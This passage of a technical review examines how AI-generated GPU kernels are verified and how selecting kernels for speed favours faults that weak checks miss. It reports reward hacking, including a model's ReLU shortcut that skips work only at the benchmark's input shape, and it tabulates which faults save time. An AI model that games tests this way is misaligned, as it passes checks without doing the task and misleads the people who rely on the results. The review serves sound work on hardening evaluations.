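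Overflow causes the same problem. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* proves, as its main example, that softmax computed without subtracting the maximum is equivalent to online softmax, which does subtract it. The two are the same function over the real numbers, but in floating point only the first returns NaN for large scores. Volta would therefore accept replacing online softmax with the version that overflows.

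One of ProofWright's examples proves that ReLU equals (x + |x|)/2 for integers of unlimited size. But in fp16, an input of 40,000 makes x + |x| overflow, so the formula returns infinity instead of 40,000.

These methods also can't detect a kernel that uses too little precision, because summing a long row in bf16 gives the same formula as summing it in fp32. In experiments by Du and colleagues, KernelBench's official check missed precision faults more often than any other family of faults, so a symbolic check doesn't fill the largest gap in that test.

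Martínez and Sorensen ran into this limitation with a matrix-vector product in which each output is a sum of 2^20 products. A simple kernel that adds the products in order differed from PyTorch by up to 53.5 and failed at tolerances of 10^-4. Kahan summation, which tracks the rounding error and corrects for it, reduced the difference to about 0.03. Both versions satisfy the same Kuiper specification, which requires only that the output approximate the correct real number and doesn't bound the error.

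They are probably wrong to describe the outputs as being of order one, a size at which an error of 53.5 would be disastrous. With uniform inputs, the outputs would be around 262,000 and the relative error about 0.02%, twice what the check allows. With standard normal inputs, rounding could hardly produce an error as large as 53.5.

Requiring proof of exact floating-point equality would avoid the problem, but it would also rule out most useful optimizations, since changing the order of a sum changes the rounding. Such proofs are practical for operations that don't round, and 14 of the 100 Kuiper kernels have them, including ReLU, clamps and maximums. For the other 86, a useful proof would have to show that the rounding error stays below a stated limit for every permitted input. Martínez and Sorensen leave such bounds to future work.

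Without error bounds, real-number proofs can also fail for acceptable kernels. RESOLVE couldn't verify a sigmoid kernel that replaces the exponential with a Taylor polynomial, because the two are different functions. Even the exponential's Taylor polynomials of degree 10 and degree 11 differ from each other. At x = 1, the difference is 1/11!, or 2.5 × 10^-8, which is smaller than the rounding error of the result in fp32. At x = 10, it is about 2,500, while the correct value of the exponential is 22,026. Whether the approximation is acceptable depends on the input range and the accuracy the user needs.

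Dirigo lets the tester specify which approximations to accept. In their main experiments, Biberstein and colleagues treat the exact GELU function and its common tanh approximation as equal. This prevents false alarms, but the verdict then also depends on the approximation being accurate enough for every user.

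## Using the checks when speed is rewarded

When a developer writes one kernel and tests it, only chance would give it a fault that the test misses. A benchmark or training run that generates many kernels and keeps the fastest one that passes is more likely to select such a fault, because some of these faults make the kernel faster.

### Picking the fastest of 100 kernels

Suppose a model writes 100 kernels for one problem and 30 are faulty. The check accepts all 70 correct kernels and misses one sixth of the faulty ones, about the rate that Du and colleagues measured for KernelBench's official check. It therefore accepts 75 kernels, of which five (6.7%) are faulty. If speed is unrelated to correctness, the fastest accepted kernel also has a 6.7% chance of being faulty.

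Suppose the running times of the correct kernels are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.2 milliseconds. The faulty kernels that pass the checks have the same spread, except that each takes a fixed percentage less time because it skips some work.

| Time saved by the fault | Fastest kernel is faulty, 5 faulty survivors | Fastest kernel is faulty, 1 faulty survivor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.7% | 1.4% |
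| 5% | 47% | 12% |
| 10% | 74% | 24% |
| 20% | 97% | 52% |

If faulty kernels take 10% less time, the fastest accepted kernel is probably wrong, even though 93% of the accepted kernels are correct. A larger search makes this worse, because with 1,000 candidates in the same proportions, 50 faulty kernels pass the checks and one of them is the fastest practically every time. The exact numbers depend on the assumed spread in speed, and a 10% saving would matter less if the correct kernels varied more.

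*AI as a Compiler* (Costa, Castes and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that translates Triton kernels directly into PTX. In each round, the agent writes several variants, and the next round can build only on those that pass the tests and run faster. A fault that the tests miss in an early round can therefore spread to every later version.

In reinforcement learning, the size of the reward matters too. If the reward were the raw speedup, the ReLU kernel that returns its input unchanged would receive a reward of 374, more than four times the combined reward for 70 correct kernels with a speedup of 1.2 each. Capping the reward would shrink this advantage but not remove it.

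### Which faults save time

Selecting kernels for speed favours only the faults that make them faster. Element-wise operations and normalizations spend most of their time moving data, so the biggest savings come from reading or writing less of it.

| Fault | Likely effect on running time |
|---|---|
| Returns the input or a stored constant | Saves nearly all of it |
| Averages only part of a tensor | Saves time roughly in proportion to the part skipped |
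| Doesn't find the row maximum in softmax | Saves up to a quarter if the kernel reads long rows three times |
| Computes a variance with the one-pass formula | Saves up to a quarter on long rows |
| Shortens fp32 inputs of a matrix product to TF32 | Up to 8 times as fast, according to Zhang and colleagues |
| Keeps running totals in 16 bits | Depends on the hardware |
| Omits a clamp, a NaN case or a barrier | Usually a small saving |
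| Uses a wrong constant or sign | None |

The saving from leaving out the maximum also depends on which correct kernel is used for comparison. A simple softmax kernel reads a long row once to find the maximum, again to sum the exponentials, and a third time to compute the outputs. Leaving out the maximum saves one of these three reads. Online softmax finds the maximum and the sum in the same read, so leaving out the maximum saves almost no memory traffic.

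The TF32 row describes a fault only if the task requires full fp32 accuracy.

The share of inserted faults that a check misses is therefore a poor guide to what happens when kernels are selected for speed. For example, the official check nearly always misses rounding a result to fp16 before storing it. But if the array is fp32, this rounding adds a conversion and saves no memory traffic, so selection for speed wouldn't favour it. Timing the mutants that survive a check would show how many are faster than the original kernel.

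### Evidence from prompted models, searches and training

The clearest evidence that models exploit narrow test inputs comes from a prompting experiment that involved no training against the check. Zhang and colleagues gave each model only the standard KernelBench prompt and kept the fastest correct kernel for each problem. GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut is unlikely to be an ordinary mistake, because it skips the computation only at the benchmark's exact input shape.

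Four tricks survived Zhang and colleagues' hidden tests. The prompt had disclosed the test inputs and their dimensions, so Zhang and colleagues removed this information and generated new kernels for those four cases. None of the tricks still worked. This suggests that hiding the inputs helps, but with only four cases, some of the tricks might have disappeared in new samples anyway.

GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88 under their stricter evaluation, mostly because the PyTorch baseline was allowed to use TF32 too. This is their best-known result, and it is easy to misread as evidence of cheating. On short sequences of operations, the faster baseline reduced the speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then reduced it only to 0.85. The hidden tests mattered more on single operations.

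Evidence from automated search is less direct. The 600 faulty programs that Biberstein and colleagues found came from Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer, which uses evolutionary search. The faults survived that search, but to show that it favoured them, someone would have to compare the speeds of faulty and correct programs for the same task.

Costa and colleagues provide some contrary evidence. Their random tests include inputs chosen to provoke overflow, underflow, cancellation and loss of precision. They later ran an extended version of Volta, one of the symbolic checkers described earlier, on kernels that the agent had written without having to pass its checks. Volta verified the kernels for 10 of 12 common operations and 6 of 10 operations from recent papers. The other six used features that Volta doesn't support, so they may still be correct. A search for speed can therefore produce correct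 formulas when the tests are varied, but Volta's proofs ignore rounding, and the experiment had no comparison group with weaker tests.

There is even less evidence from training. Du and colleagues cite Kevin, a model that Baronio and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning in 2025, as a case of reward hacking against KernelBench's check. Reward hacking includes any way of earning reward without doing the task, such as calling the PyTorch reference, so the citation alone doesn't show that Kevin exploited narrow inputs. Costa and colleagues mention two more systems trained with reinforcement learning, CUDA-L1 and Dr. Kernel. They say Dr. Kernel's methods were designed partly to limit reward hacking, which suggests that its developers encountered or expected the problem.

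robust-kbench, which Lange and colleagues published in 2025, is an attempt to make the check itself harder to exploit. According to Du and colleagues, it hardens the input shapes and the timing. Zhang and colleagues add that it uses language models as an extra, informal check on correctness. Varying the shape alone would miss the ReLU shortcut, so a check also has to vary the values at the benchmark's own shape.

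No published experiment appears to have trained the same model under a weak check and a strong one and compared the results. Such an experiment would give both runs the same tasks and computing budget, and test both on inputs that neither had used for reward. If training teaches a model to exploit narrow inputs, the gap between its pass rates on the training check and on the new inputs should grow over time, and faster under the weak check. Until someone runs this experiment, the claim that weak checks teach models to write faulty kernels is a reasonable inference from how rewards work and from what prompted models already do.

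### What the stronger checks cost

| Check | Reported running cost |
|---|---|
| numoracle | 4.9 to 13.8 milliseconds per check, a median of 83 times the kernel's running time |
| Racer | 5.5 to 30.3 seconds per kernel on average, depending on the tensor size |
| Dirigo, searching for a fault | 93.2% of the faults it found took under a minute, and 97.3% under two |
| Dirigo, checking every output location | Under an hour for an estimated 58% of programs without a known fault, up to 7 years for others |

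numoracle's ratio sounds high, but the Liger kernels that Shi timed ran for only 87 to 168 microseconds. Computing the reference and its error bounds brings the total to about 21 milliseconds. One numoracle check therefore takes roughly as long as KernelBench's 100 timed runs. The ratio could be much higher for large matrix products, because many GPUs are slow at fp64.

Racer's averages come from 38 kernels that Vu and Tan proved equivalent at three sizes. One attention kernel took 17 seconds at its original size and 71 seconds at four times that size. Dirigo takes a median of 18 seconds to run and record the two programs, and its search then finds a typical fault in about 2 seconds.

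To check 10,000 candidates, numoracle would need about 3.5 minutes of computing time per test input. Racer would need about 84 hours at 30 seconds per kernel, and Dirigo about two weeks at two minutes per program. Checking only the 100 fastest candidates would take Racer 50 minutes and Dirigo a little over three hours. All of this work can run in parallel, and it is cheap compared with some searches. Costa and colleagues, for example, spent roughly $5 to $12 on language-model calls to find a good matrix product or convolution.

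The bigger drawback of proving every candidate correct may be slower kernels. When Costa and colleagues required a proof from the original Volta during the search, the agent had to avoid instructions that Volta didn't support. The table gives the speed of the best kernels relative to Triton's on an NVIDIA B200.

| Operation | Proof required | Tests only |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Matrix-vector product | 1.15 | 1.15 |
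| Matrix product | 0.24 | 1.03 |
| FlashAttention | 0.78 | 1.37 |
| Convolution | 0.77 | 1.35 |

Volta grew from 42,000 to 60,000 lines of code to support the newer instructions, and a mistake in any of the added instruction models could make a proof wrong.

### Cheap checks first, expensive checks last

These costs suggest the following order:

1. Test every candidate on a few varied inputs, including at least one ordinary random input and one designed for the operation. In the study by Du and colleagues, even a single well-chosen input caught more mutants (87.1%) than the five official ones. Changing signs, magnitudes and, where the task allows it, shapes costs little more.
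2. Check the survivors with error bounds derived for each input. Someone has to write a reference that states where the kernel may round, but only once per task. Shi's references for Liger's kernels take 10 to 29 lines each.
3. Run a symbolic checker on the fastest survivors before reporting a speedup or deploying a kernel. The derived bounds are still necessary at this stage because the symbolic checkers ignore rounding.

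If the symbolic checker rejects the fastest kernel, its counterexample should become a test input for all the other candidates. In the example with five faulty survivors, several may share the same fault, and this one input could remove all of those. Going straight to the second-fastest kernel could repeat the slow symbolic check on the same fault.

During training, a trainer could run the symbolic checker on the highest-scoring kernels from each round and a small random sample of the rest. Checking only the best kernels at the end is too late, because faulty kernels have already influenced the model by then.

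Symbolic checkers often can't determine whether a kernel is correct, so the training system needs a rule for those cases. Accepting every undecided kernel rewards code that the checker can't handle, but rejecting them all may lose much of the speed, as in the experiment with Volta. A middle course is to let these kernels compete but label their speedups as unverified. Dirigo's 221 unconfirmed differences also belong in this group, because it found no input that reproduced the error on the real programs.

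### When false alarms affect learning

A false alarm does limited harm when the goal is to find one good kernel. If a check wrongly rejects 7 of 70 correct candidates, the best of the remaining 63 is usually almost as fast as the best of all 70. In training, random false alarms add noise to the reward, but if the check consistently rejects correct kernels that use a good technique, the model learns to avoid that technique.

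For example, if the reward for an RMSNorm gradient kernel came from a strict comparison with PyTorch's less accurate bf16 reference, a model would score higher by copying PyTorch's extra roundings.

False alarms also add up when a kernel has to pass many tests. If each of 20 inputs has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a correct kernel passes all 20 tests 82% of the time. At 5%, it passes them all only 36% of the time.

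Adjusting a fixed tolerance doesn't solve this. Shi tried 400 ways of tuning tolerances for Liger's kernels. Those with at most 1% false alarms on every group of inputs caught no more than 31 of 53 mutants, and allowing 10% raised that maximum to 42. numoracle caught 50 without a false alarm. When numoracle's result is inconclusive, a trainer can replace the input instead of giving the kernel a reward of zero.

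### Hiding the tests but stating the requirements

Even if a model never sees the inputs in a fixed set of hidden tests, each reward during training carries some information about those tests, and a long run gives the model many chances to adapt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could anticipate their four input transformations. They also warn that telling a model which hidden test it failed could help it fit that test without fixing the fault.

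Trainers can reserve whole input generators for evaluation and never use them for reward. New random numbers from the training generator aren't enough, because they miss the same kinds of errors. If the reward uses uniform inputs between 0 and 1, the reserved generators might produce negative numbers, long tails or rows with a large offset. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a language model read each kernel, guess what the kernel assumes about its inputs and write a test that violates the assumption.

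The task description should still state what the kernel must support. Otherwise the model has no information about whether skipping a case is a permitted optimization or a fault. Costa and colleagues give their agent the tensor dimensions, the launch settings and the target GPU, and define a correct kernel as one that agrees with the original on every legal input. The agent can then legitimately save time by omitting a boundary check that is never needed at the stated dimensions.

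For softmax, a complete description might read as follows:

- Rows have 1 to 4,096 scores in fp16, and the kernel keeps its running sum in fp32.
- Finite scores can have any value that fp16 can represent.
- A score of −∞ marks a masked position, and a fully masked row returns zeros.
- A NaN or +∞ anywhere in a row makes the whole row NaN.
- The kernel may flush subnormal outputs to zero.

This tells the model which values matter without revealing which ones the test will use. The reference must follow the same rules, so a tester who uses PyTorch's softmax has to change its result for fully masked rows from NaN to zeros. The last rule also requires the comparison to accept zero wherever the correct output is subnormal.
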